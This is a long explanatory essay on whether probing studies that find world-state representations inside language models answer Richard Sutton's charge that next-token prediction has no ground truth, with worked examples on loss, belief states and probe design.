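# Do internal world representations answer the charge that language models have no ground truth?

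## What does it mean to say that language models have no ground truth?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most of the information in these models comes from training them to make this prediction on an enormous body of mostly human writing.

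Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks imitating text is the wrong way to learn about the world. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts. Sutton argues that a model that imitates text learns what people would say rather than what will happen, so it has no *ground truth*, meaning no outcome against which to check a prediction or an action. A common reply is that researchers have found board positions, the locations of cities and the dates of events in the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Many people conclude from this that such a network must have a model of the world.

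Whether the reply works depends on what the charge asserts, and that is hard to see without some idea of how training goes.

### Learning from the next word

Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next, which sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

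The next word in the text is in fact "all". The training procedure looks up the probability that the network gave to that word and computes a penalty, the *loss*:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the penalty for a probability of 0.44 is about 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", which the network gave a probability of 0.08, the penalty would have been about 2.53. A probability of 1 for the right word would have made the penalty zero. The procedure averages this penalty over all the positions in a batch of text, then shifts the network's *weights*, the numbers that training sets, in the direction that lowers the average. Repeating this over the whole corpus is called *pretraining*.

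Nobody has to label the data, since the correct answer at each point is the next word in the corpus. The network's own guesses don't enter the context. If it predicts "the" where the corpus has "all", the error adds to the loss, but the training procedure still puts "all" into the context and moves on. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing.

Weights differ from *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes a particular input. Once training stops, the weights stay the same, but the network computes new activations for each input, such as a question typed into a chatbot. The experiments behind the common reply all examine activations.

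*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the training corpus as essentially the whole web, or a massive portion of it, plus code repositories and digitized books. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Its corpus was not purely human-written, because the firm that curated the data generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them with methods that rephrase web pages. A rephrased page still gets its content from whoever wrote the original, so this probably changes little for Sutton's argument.

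After pretraining, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and increasingly on tasks whose results can be checked. Sutton's charge applies most directly to pretraining, but his critics often have the later stages in mind.

### What Sutton said

Sutton made the argument in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel gave the usual view that a network would have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that imitating people is not the same as building a world model, because "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people." He said a system with a world model could predict what would happen, whereas language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say".

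Sutton's account of ground truth has two parts. In reinforcement learning, reward determines whether an action was good. In learning a model of the world, which he calls the simpler case, "you predict and then you see what happens". Someone who forecasts rain and then looks out of the window has this second kind of ground truth, without any reward. He thinks language models have neither kind.

Patel objected that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton granted that it will answer the question, but denied that the answer is a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model will not be surprised or change if the user says something else. Patel asked whether next-token prediction does exactly this, by making a guess and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is "what they should say", and not "what the world will give them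 in response to what they do".

Patel and Sutton disagree partly because they were describing different stages. Patel was describing training, where the loss literally measures surprise and the weights change in response. Sutton was mostly describing a finished model in conversation, whose weights stay fixed. The rest of their disagreement is real, because even during training the surprise is about the next word of a document, not the effect of anything the model did.

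Sutton also rejected the view, held by many researchers, that a pretrained model is a good starting point, or *prior*, from which a system could then learn from experience. He said, "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth". Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and he sees nothing in the language-model setup that the guess could be about.

### Three claims in one

Sutton moves quickly among several complaints, and a good answer to one can leave the others standing.

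The *target claim* is that the model predicts what people say, not what happens. Suppose someone keeping a diary of the temperature at home misreads the thermometer one evening and writes 16 degrees when the room is at 19. In pretraining, a model that gives a high probability to 19 incurs a high loss, and a model that gives it to 16 incurs a low one. The loss formula contains a correct answer, so there is something to be right about in a thin sense, but that answer is what the diarist wrote, so it isn't ground truth in Sutton's sense. Patel conceded this much in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a follow-up from October 2025. He wrote "Agreed" in reply to an imagined objection that the next token is not ground truth, only what a human was likely to say.

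The *feedback claim* is that the world's responses to a model's output never correct the model. During pretraining the corpus is fixed and teacher forcing discards the model's guesses, so the model does nothing to which the world could respond. After release people do respond, but their responses don't change the weights. Patel pointed out that models adapt within a conversation. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem will drop an approach midway and start again. Sutton did not accept this as the kind of change he meant, and he has not changed his view since. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he repeated that "the weights never change". Javed, his former student and now his co-founder, acknowledged in the same interview that the code editor Cursor updates some of its models from batches of user data, which he considered an inefficient form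 of continual learning. So the feedback claim describes the usual practice, with exceptions.

The *goal claim* is that nothing defines a right or wrong output for the model. In Sutton's words, "There's no right thing to say." When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton replied that a goal has to be about changing the world, and that predicting tokens doesn't change them. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but distinguished it from the empirical world, where a system has to learn its consequences.

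A system could escape one of these claims but not another. A network that forecasts tomorrow's rain and updates its weights each morning against the actual weather predicts events and learns from its errors, but it has no goal beyond accuracy. A chatbot trained to win high ratings from people has something closer to a goal, but it learns to predict human opinion rather than events.

### Where things stand and what happens next

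The word "model" causes trouble of its own in this debate, so it helps to have two narrower terms. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets them out in the standard notation of reinforcement learning. At time *t* the world is in some state *s*ₜ, and an agent takes an action *a*ₜ. The next state then follows a probability distribution that depends on both:

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

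The *world state* is how things stand at a moment. A *transition model* estimates the distribution of the next state, or of the next observation, given the current one and an action. The agent may see only part of the state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it has seen.

In the room with the thermometer, it is 18 degrees inside and 8 outside. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the two temperatures, and the heating adds 2 degrees if it is on. The world state is the pair of temperatures. The transition model gives 18 − 1 + 2 = 19 degrees after an hour with the heating on, and 17 with it off. A policy might be to switch the heating on whenever the room falls below 20. Someone could know that the room is at 18 degrees without knowing whether the switch on the wall will make it warmer or colder.

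Suppose we train a language model on many such diaries, with entries like "eight degrees outside, eighteen in the living room, turned the heating on, nineteen an hour later". To predict "turned the heating on", the model has to anticipate what the diarist will do, which makes it a model of the diarist's policy. To predict "nineteen", it has to anticipate how the room's temperature will change. Zhu points out that, in general, the joint probability of an action and the observation after it is a policy term multiplied by a transition term, and that next-token prediction on a record of alternating observations and actions trains both with the same loss.

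This weakens the target claim as Sutton stated it, since people write down much of what happens after they act, but does not refute it. If the diarist always turns the heating on at 18 degrees, no diary in the corpus records how the room's temperature changes from 18 degrees with the heating off. A model could therefore predict every entry perfectly and still be wrong about that. Zhu similarly warns that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

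A developer can also change what the model has to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the next observation from a software environment, given the history and the agent's current action. If the agent runs a Python script, for example, the model has to predict the error message that the computer returns. The output is still text, but the computer's actual response determines the correct answer, rather than how people tend to write. So whether the target claim is true of a text-predicting network depends on what developers put in its training data.

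### The reply from inside the network

The simplest reply is that researchers have found world states inside language models, so the models must represent more than speakers. Researchers usually look for these states with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Zhu cites the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, whose activations carry information about the board.

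The reply does bear on the target claim. Sutton infers that the network learns a model of speakers because the loss scores its predictions of the next word. That inference is open to doubt, because a network might get good at predicting words by keeping track of the things the words describe. If a probe could read 18 degrees out of the diary model's activations, even where the entry said only "two degrees colder than yesterday", that would be evidence that the network does this. But that entry and the previous day's together already determine the temperature, so the probe would show only that the network had worked out what the text implies, and Sutton could still say that it had borrowed the diarist's picture of the room.

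Sutton has a further answer, based on his own description of an agent. In the interview he listed four parts: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that builds "your sense of where you are now", and a transition model, which is the belief about what will happen if you do something. A probe that finds the current temperature has found something like the product of perception. Sutton's complaint was that language models cannot predict what will happen, which requires the later temperatures, the 19 and the 17. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026), which argues for separating world models from language generation, makes a similar argument. It accepts that sequence models develop representations of the world, but objects that next-token prediction provides "no direct incentive to model causal structure".

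Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. Zhu defines one broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and by that definition a network that tracks the temperature already has one. A stricter definition requires both a representation of state and a transition model, and by that definition it remains an open question whether language models have one. Patel thinks language models have clearly developed a deep representation of the world, and he objects that denying them the term defines a world model by how it is built rather than by what it can do. But he also says that they are not specifically trained to model how their actions will affect the world.

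It is much less clear that the reply answers the feedback claim. Suppose the boiler breaks, and the diary records that the heating was on but the temperature an hour later was 17. The activations will shift as the model processes that line, and a probe would presumably read 17. Patel would call this a kind of learning. Sutton would point out that the weights haven't changed, and that the model will predict 19 again the next day if given a fresh diary from the same house. Better probes won't settle this, because Patel and Sutton could agree on every reading and still disagree about whether an update to the activations counts as correction.

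Internal world representations seem even less able to answer the claim about goals. An accurate internal record that a room is at 18 degrees doesn't settle whether 18 is too cold, and so whether to turn on the heating. It also doesn't make "eighteen" the right thing to say. If the diarists in the training data tend to exaggerate the cold, a model gets a lower loss by tracking the true temperature and then writing down a lower one.

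## Does predicting what people write require a model of the world?

Many researchers think that the point about diarists who exaggerate the cold holds for text in general. A predictor that infers the causes of what people write should do better than one that uses only which words tend to follow which. This argument is about what a predictor must do to reach a low loss, whatever its internals, so it doesn't rely on evidence from probes.

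### Text that its writer could not have guessed

The best-known version of this argument is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was answering people who thought that a network trained to imitate human writing could never outdo the humans who wrote it.

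Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could pick 89 and 97, multiply them and type "8633, 89, 97". A predictor reads the row from left to right, so after seeing 8633 it has to find the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can produce the row in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the factors from the product. Yudkowsky granted that GPTs won't manage this for large primes. He argued that the loss keeps rewarding improvement well past the ability of the person who wrote the text.

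Two of his other examples, the results section of a scientific paper and the news of a particular day, bear more directly on Sutton's charge. If a chemist honestly reports that a reaction had a yield of 62%, what the chemist would say and what happened are the same. A model that could work out the yield from the description of the method would have a lower loss than one that had learned only how chemists write. For text like this, the target claim is wrong about what the loss scores. Yudkowsky borrowed a phrase from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

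This establishes an incentive to model chemistry, but not that training produces a network that does. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that existing architectures could ever become that good at prediction. To complete every worked example of an encryption key on the web, for instance, a network would have to factor numbers far too large for anyone to factor. A network can also lower its loss in easier ways. If it can't work out the yield, it can learn that chemists seldom publish very low yields and spread its probability accordingly, which takes knowledge of chemists rather than chemistry.

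Other commenters objected to the title, saying that a network trained to predict isn't necessarily a predictor in any deeper sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar argument and adds that, at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next piece of sense data. If anything, the comparison supports Sutton, because sense data come from the world and change with what the person does, while most tokens come from people.

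### Predicting the speaker

The immediate cause of an opinion or a piece of advice is the writer's state of mind. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a network trained to predict such text will sometimes come to represent the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. One of its examples is a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Predicting the rest of the sentence requires some idea of what else a person with that belief would believe, and knowing about rutabagas is little help.

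Andreas demonstrated the effect with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with a single author per article, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them without labels for the authors. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

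So the network had learned who was speaking and what that speaker would say next. It could not have learned whether the A-type or the B-type authors were right, because nothing in the encyclopedia depended on the answer. Andreas draws the same conclusion about real models. He says that if the people who wrote a corpus disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, since beliefs belong to the individual agents it models in context.

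Sutton complained that language models mimic people, who have models of the world. On Andreas's account that is right, but the complaint concedes a good deal, because a close mimic has to copy much of what those people believe. Which beliefs a model expresses, though, depends on the speaker it is imitating. Andreas cites an early test of this, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans asked language models questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, 58% were true, and when it was full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20% were. None of the prompts contained information about the questions themselves. These models were of the GPT-3 generation, and developers have since trained chatbots to answer more like Professor Smith. Truth probes are meant to test whether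 a network also represents what is true independently of any speaker.

### Tracking a hidden state

The intuition that prediction requires knowledge of causes can be stated exactly. In a simple example, a town is either rainy all day or dry all day, each with probability 0.5. Witnesses write down "rain" or "dry" one after another, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A predictor sees the reports but never the weather.

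The first witness writes "rain". If it is raining, that report had a probability of 0.8, and if it is dry, 0.2. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.40 for rain and 0.10 for dry, and dividing both by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.80 and 0.20. The second witness also writes "rain". The same step gives 0.64 and 0.04, with a sum of 0.68, so the probability of rain is now 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. The chance that the third witness will write "rain" is therefore

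0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76

No other forecast has a lower expected loss. A predictor that ignored the first two reports and forecast 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.69 on the third, against 0.55 for the best forecast. To reach 0.55, the predictor has to retain the 0.94 or an equivalent number, such as the number of rain reports minus the number of dry ones.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, apply this to any *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between states nobody sees and emits a token at each move. The *belief state* is the list of probabilities that an observer should give to the hidden states after reading the tokens so far. If η is the current belief state and the next token is *x*, the new one is

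η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Row *i*, column *j* of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. In the town the weather doesn't change between reports, so the matrix for "rain" has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reproduces the arithmetic above.

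The best predictor has to keep information that it doesn't need for the next token. Consider a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a predictor that forgot it would do just as well at that step. But it could then do no better than chance on the third bit.

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on the output of simple hidden processes. They computed the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear map to it from the network's activations. For a process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the map recovered that fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input,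 the map's output collapsed to a point.

The process with the two random bits was the better test, since many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the correct belief states and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token forecasts, the R² was 0.31. So the representations included information that was useful only for later predictions. The processes were tiny, though, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the experiment didn't test whether the network used the representations to update its forecasts.

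Later work partly addresses both points. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights, long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these processes, which were therefore almost certainly absent from the models' training data. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief state from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with one from a different string. This moved the model's forecast towards what the new belief state implied, whereas inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

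This is good evidence that ordinary language models track the hidden states of processes they weren't trained on. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and they acknowledge that the edits may have worked mainly through the part of the belief state that determines the next token. The forecasts also weren't optimal. For most of the processes, the largest featured model did about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

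Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. He had a language model write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations, at every token, in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one drifted between neighbours. He then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A probe on that transformer identified the active direction 58% of the time, against 13% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer that knew the whole set-up. The R² for the belief state was 0.49, much weaker than in the letter experiments. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of following the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognizing the directions and only a little from learning how they change.

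In this case, the transformer tracked a setting inside the machine that wrote the text, a real hidden cause unrelated to what the documents were about.

### The same reports under different weather

In another version of the town, the only difference is that the witnesses repeat a rumour instead of looking outside. Each morning a rumour goes round that it is raining or that it is dry, with equal probability, and the rumour matches the weather 60% of the time. Every witness tries to repeat the rumour and does so correctly 80% of the time.

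After two reports of rain, the probability that the rumour says rain is 0.94, by exactly the same arithmetic as before, and the probability that the third witness will write "rain" is again 0.76. But the probability that it is raining is

0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.59

| | Witnesses look outside | Witnesses repeat the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Next report is "rain", before any reports | 0.50 | 0.50 |
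| Next report is "rain", after one report of rain | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Next report is "rain", after two reports of rain | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| It is raining, after two reports of rain | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| It is raining, after a great many reports of rain | nearly 1 | nearly 0.60 |

Every possible sequence of reports has the same probability in both towns, so training on the reports can produce different networks only by chance. A researcher who probed the network would find the 0.94 in either town. Calling it "the probability of rain" would be right in the town where the witnesses look outside and badly wrong in the town with the rumour.

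This is consistent with the theory of belief states, which is about what matters for later text. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, and they expect a network to represent the smallest one that does. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that if two contexts lead to the same *predictive vector*, the list of numbers that determines all the forecasts, then the difference between them can't affect the future. The weather behind the rumour makes no difference to later text, so the theory doesn't require a network to represent it.

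*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts that researchers in reinforcement learning had already proposed defining a system's state by what it predicts, under the name predictive state representations. Sutton co-wrote the 2001 paper that introduced them. Its predictions were about what an agent would observe after taking a given series of actions. A predictor in the town takes no actions, but if it could open a window, it could tell the two towns apart at once.

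In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make this ambiguity a general objection. Many different states of the world can produce the same words, so they call recovering states from text "fundamentally under-determined". They also doubt that more data alone would fully resolve the problem, though they argue for this rather than prove it. In the town with the rumour, they are right if more data means more witnesses, because even a million reports of rain would leave the probability of rain at 0.60.

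Suppose the corpus also includes the log of a rain gauge that is right 95% of the time. Witnesses who look outside will agree with the gauge 77% of the time, and witnesses who repeat the rumour only 55% of the time. The two towns now produce different text, and the best predictor of the second town's combined corpus has to track two hidden causes instead of one. The statistics still don't identify which cause is the weather. But if reports of flooded roads and cancelled football matches also agree with the gauge, a shared belief becomes an increasingly implausible explanation for them all. The rumour is therefore a poor model of text about everyday physical facts, which many people observe and record in different ways. It is a better model of text on topics where writers mostly copy each other, such as the common misconceptions in Lin, Hilton and Evans's questions.

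### The octopus and the unit test

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the best-known argument that no amount of text is enough on its own to learn what words mean. In its thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus who has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict very well how each of them will reply. He then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. He manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so he has nothing useful to tell her.

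According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate. They argue that nobody can learn that relation from the form of the words alone. Andreas's encyclopedia partly answers this, since his network recovered something about the writers from form alone. But Sutton's charge would stand even if a model understood every intention perfectly.

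The octopus argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about predictors. The real correspondent would have had some advice about the bear, so an octopus who predicted him perfectly would have given it. Yudkowsky describes how much a perfect predictor would have to know, while Bender and Koller ask whether the messages on the cable contain that knowledge. The answer depends a great deal on the messages. The octopus overheard two people, whereas language models train on most of the web, including a lot of advice about bears. A current chatbot would probably tell the islander something sensible. Even in 2021, Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that it might be premature to doubt that future models could understand language, since they knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

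Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, tried to settle this question mathematically. Programmers write unit tests that assert that two expressions have the same value. A line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` stops the program with an error if the two sides differ. Because programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, a corpus of code contains a good deal of evidence about what the code does when it runs. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that could check any assertion, and asked whether it could compute a representation of each expression good enough to decide whether any two expressions are equal in any context.

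If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can represent those values by checking which expressions are equal. With sums of whole numbers, for example, it can do this without knowing what a number is. To represent "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one equal to "2+2". The position of that string in the order is the representation. "4" gets the same representation because the search stops at the same string, while "5" gets a different one.

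The method fails when the value of an expression depends on its surroundings. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programs with a function that returns whether *n* is less than *M*. The value of *n* varies from program to program, while *M* is fixed but unknown to the learner, and may be infinite. To represent the function, the learner has to determine *M*. If the function returns true for every *n* up to a million, *M* could be a million and one or infinite, and however many more values the learner checks, the same kind of doubt remains. So no learner can succeed on the whole family with finitely many checks. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

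They take the result as support for Bender and Koller, but the support seems weak. The result requires the representation to be right in every context, including for values of *n* that nobody will ever write, and a low loss doesn't require that. A person who ran the program would also be in the same position as the learner, because running it for a given *n* reveals the same thing as an assertion. The obstacle is that the evidence is finite, which would be true even if none of it were text. In the town with the rumour, the obstacle is the text, because a look out of the window would settle the question and no number of further reports would.

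## What would a probe have to show to answer the charge?

A researcher who probes the network in the town with the rumour can observe the world directly, which the network cannot do. A probe compares a network's activations with facts the researcher already has, so what it can show depends partly on where those facts come from.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a trained network and records the activations, usually at one *layer*, or stage of the network's computation. The researcher also labels each input with the answer to some question, such as whether the heating is on, then trains a small model to predict the answer from the activations. The network's own weights don't change.

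In a linear probe, each possible answer gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

probabilities of the answers = softmax(*A***h** + **b**)

Here **h** is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights in *A* and the constants in **b**. Suppose **h** has two numbers, 2 and −1. If the weights for "on" are 0.5 and −0.5 and the constant is 0, the score for "on" is 1.5. If the weights for "off" are both 0 and the constant is 0.5, the score for "off" is 0.5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the heating was on, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training adjusts *A* and **b** to lower it. In real models, **h** usually has thousands of numbers. For a quantity such as temperature, the probe skips the softmax and uses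 a single weighted sum as its estimate. Researchers often score these estimates with R², which is 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

A nonlinear probe adds a step in the middle:

probabilities of the answers = softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁**h**))

The function *g* replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe compute things that no weighted sum can. One example is the process that emits two random bits, *x* and *y*, and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ. If a network's activations stored only *x* and *y*, no linear probe could reliably predict the third bit. A nonlinear probe could compute *g*(*x* − *y*) + *g*(*y* − *x*), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. It would predict the third bit perfectly even though the network had never computed it.

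Researchers test a probe on inputs they didn't use to train it, but the score means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One comparison is the same probe fitted to a network with random weights, which often does surprisingly well. Another is a probe fitted to static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Some researchers also estimate a ceiling, for example from how well people do at the task.

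### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for probes that learn the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using 45 labels such as plural noun. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. Nothing about a word makes its random label the right one, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing which word has which label. They then defined

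selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A probe that can memorize almost any labelling gives weak evidence about the network, even if it scores well on the real labels. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real labels barely changed, but its accuracy on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

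Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to this measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that memorizing is a large part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to penalize a probe for it. They recommend the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates how much information the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe the paper compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

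The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If the question is how much someone could work out from the activations, Pimentel and colleagues are right to want the strongest probe. But the charge is about what the network itself has computed, and a strong probe makes that harder to tell. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. A network trained on lists of moves in a board game might store only a compressed copy of the list. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could recover the list and work out the position on the board, and we would wrongly attribute that computation to the network. A linear probe isn't powerful enough to do this.

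Some recent controls test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use in a given experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from early steps helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a step was. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. The equivalent for a probe of room temperature would be to shuffle the temperatures among entries from January, since a probe could do quite well just by detecting that it is winter.

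### Does the network use what the probe finds?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but the network may never use that information. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing. In one experiment that he reviews, he and two colleagues trained networks on data in which one property of the sentences never varied, so tracking it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property.

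Researchers therefore run *interventions*, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes. One kind deletes a property by fitting a linear probe, removing whatever that probe relies on from the activations, and repeating with a new probe on what is left. Elazar and colleagues did this with properties such as parts of speech in a 2021 study that Belinkov describes. They found that removing a property that a probe could read very well did not always make the model's word predictions much worse.

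The other kind changes the property to a new value. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single activation indicated whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that activation at zero and positive text when they held it at one. This is good evidence that the network uses the activation. But the activation stands for the reviewer's mood, so Sutton could accept the whole result without giving up the charge.

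An edit that doesn't change the model's output is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer may store the same information at several layers, so editing one layer can have no effect even if the network uses the information.

### What counts as representing something?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards that require more than a good probe score. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property of the input. They must carry information about the property (*information*), the system must use that information to perform its task (*use*), and it must be possible in principle for the activations to represent the property incorrectly (*misrepresentation*). In one imagined case, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced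 waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation works only if something in the network stands for "verb" and can be present when the word is not a verb.

Misrepresentation matters most for the charge, because a mere correlation can't be mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several fields, gives the example of brain activity that treats face-like objects as faces. This is a mistake only if we assume that faces are what matters to the animal. The diarist who read 16 degrees in a room at 19 raises the same problem. Suppose a probe reads 16 from the activations at that entry. The activations are wrong if they represent the room's temperature, but right if they represent the diarist's belief. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which includes a measure of which outputs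 are better. In pretraining that measure is the loss, which is lower for 16, so it is natural to say that the activations represent the diarist's belief.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* similarly argues that language models as a whole represent a class of appropriate linguistic production and not the world directly. *Representation in large language models* (2025), by contrast, argues that a general account should not depend on a choice of task, and it leaves out misrepresentation. This approach rules out an easy verdict for Sutton, but it also leaves fewer grounds for deciding between the room and the diarist.

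In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for a model to represent sentences as true or false in a way that resembles belief, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to be right (*accuracy*), and they should be consistent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out true (*coherence*). The same probe should work across subjects such as geography and arithmetic (*uniformity*), and the model should rely on the representation in choosing what to write (*use*). Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant, since a representation of truth can always mark a false sentence as true.

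They acknowledge a weakness in the accuracy condition that bears directly on the charge. Researchers can only score a truth probe on settled questions, and on those the true answer is usually also the one most Westerners believe. Coherence doesn't separate truth from majority Western belief either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent. The other two conditions don't obviously help, since a model could rely on the majority view in everything it writes, whatever the subject.

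Li and colleagues define a world model in a way that keeps the world and the data apart, which they say the probing literature doesn't always do. In the diary example, *W* is the house, α is everything the diarist does to turn it into an entry, and *f*₁ is the network up to the layer where the probe sits. The activations contain a model of the temperature if, at least approximately,

*g*(*f*₁(α(*W*))) = φ(*W*)

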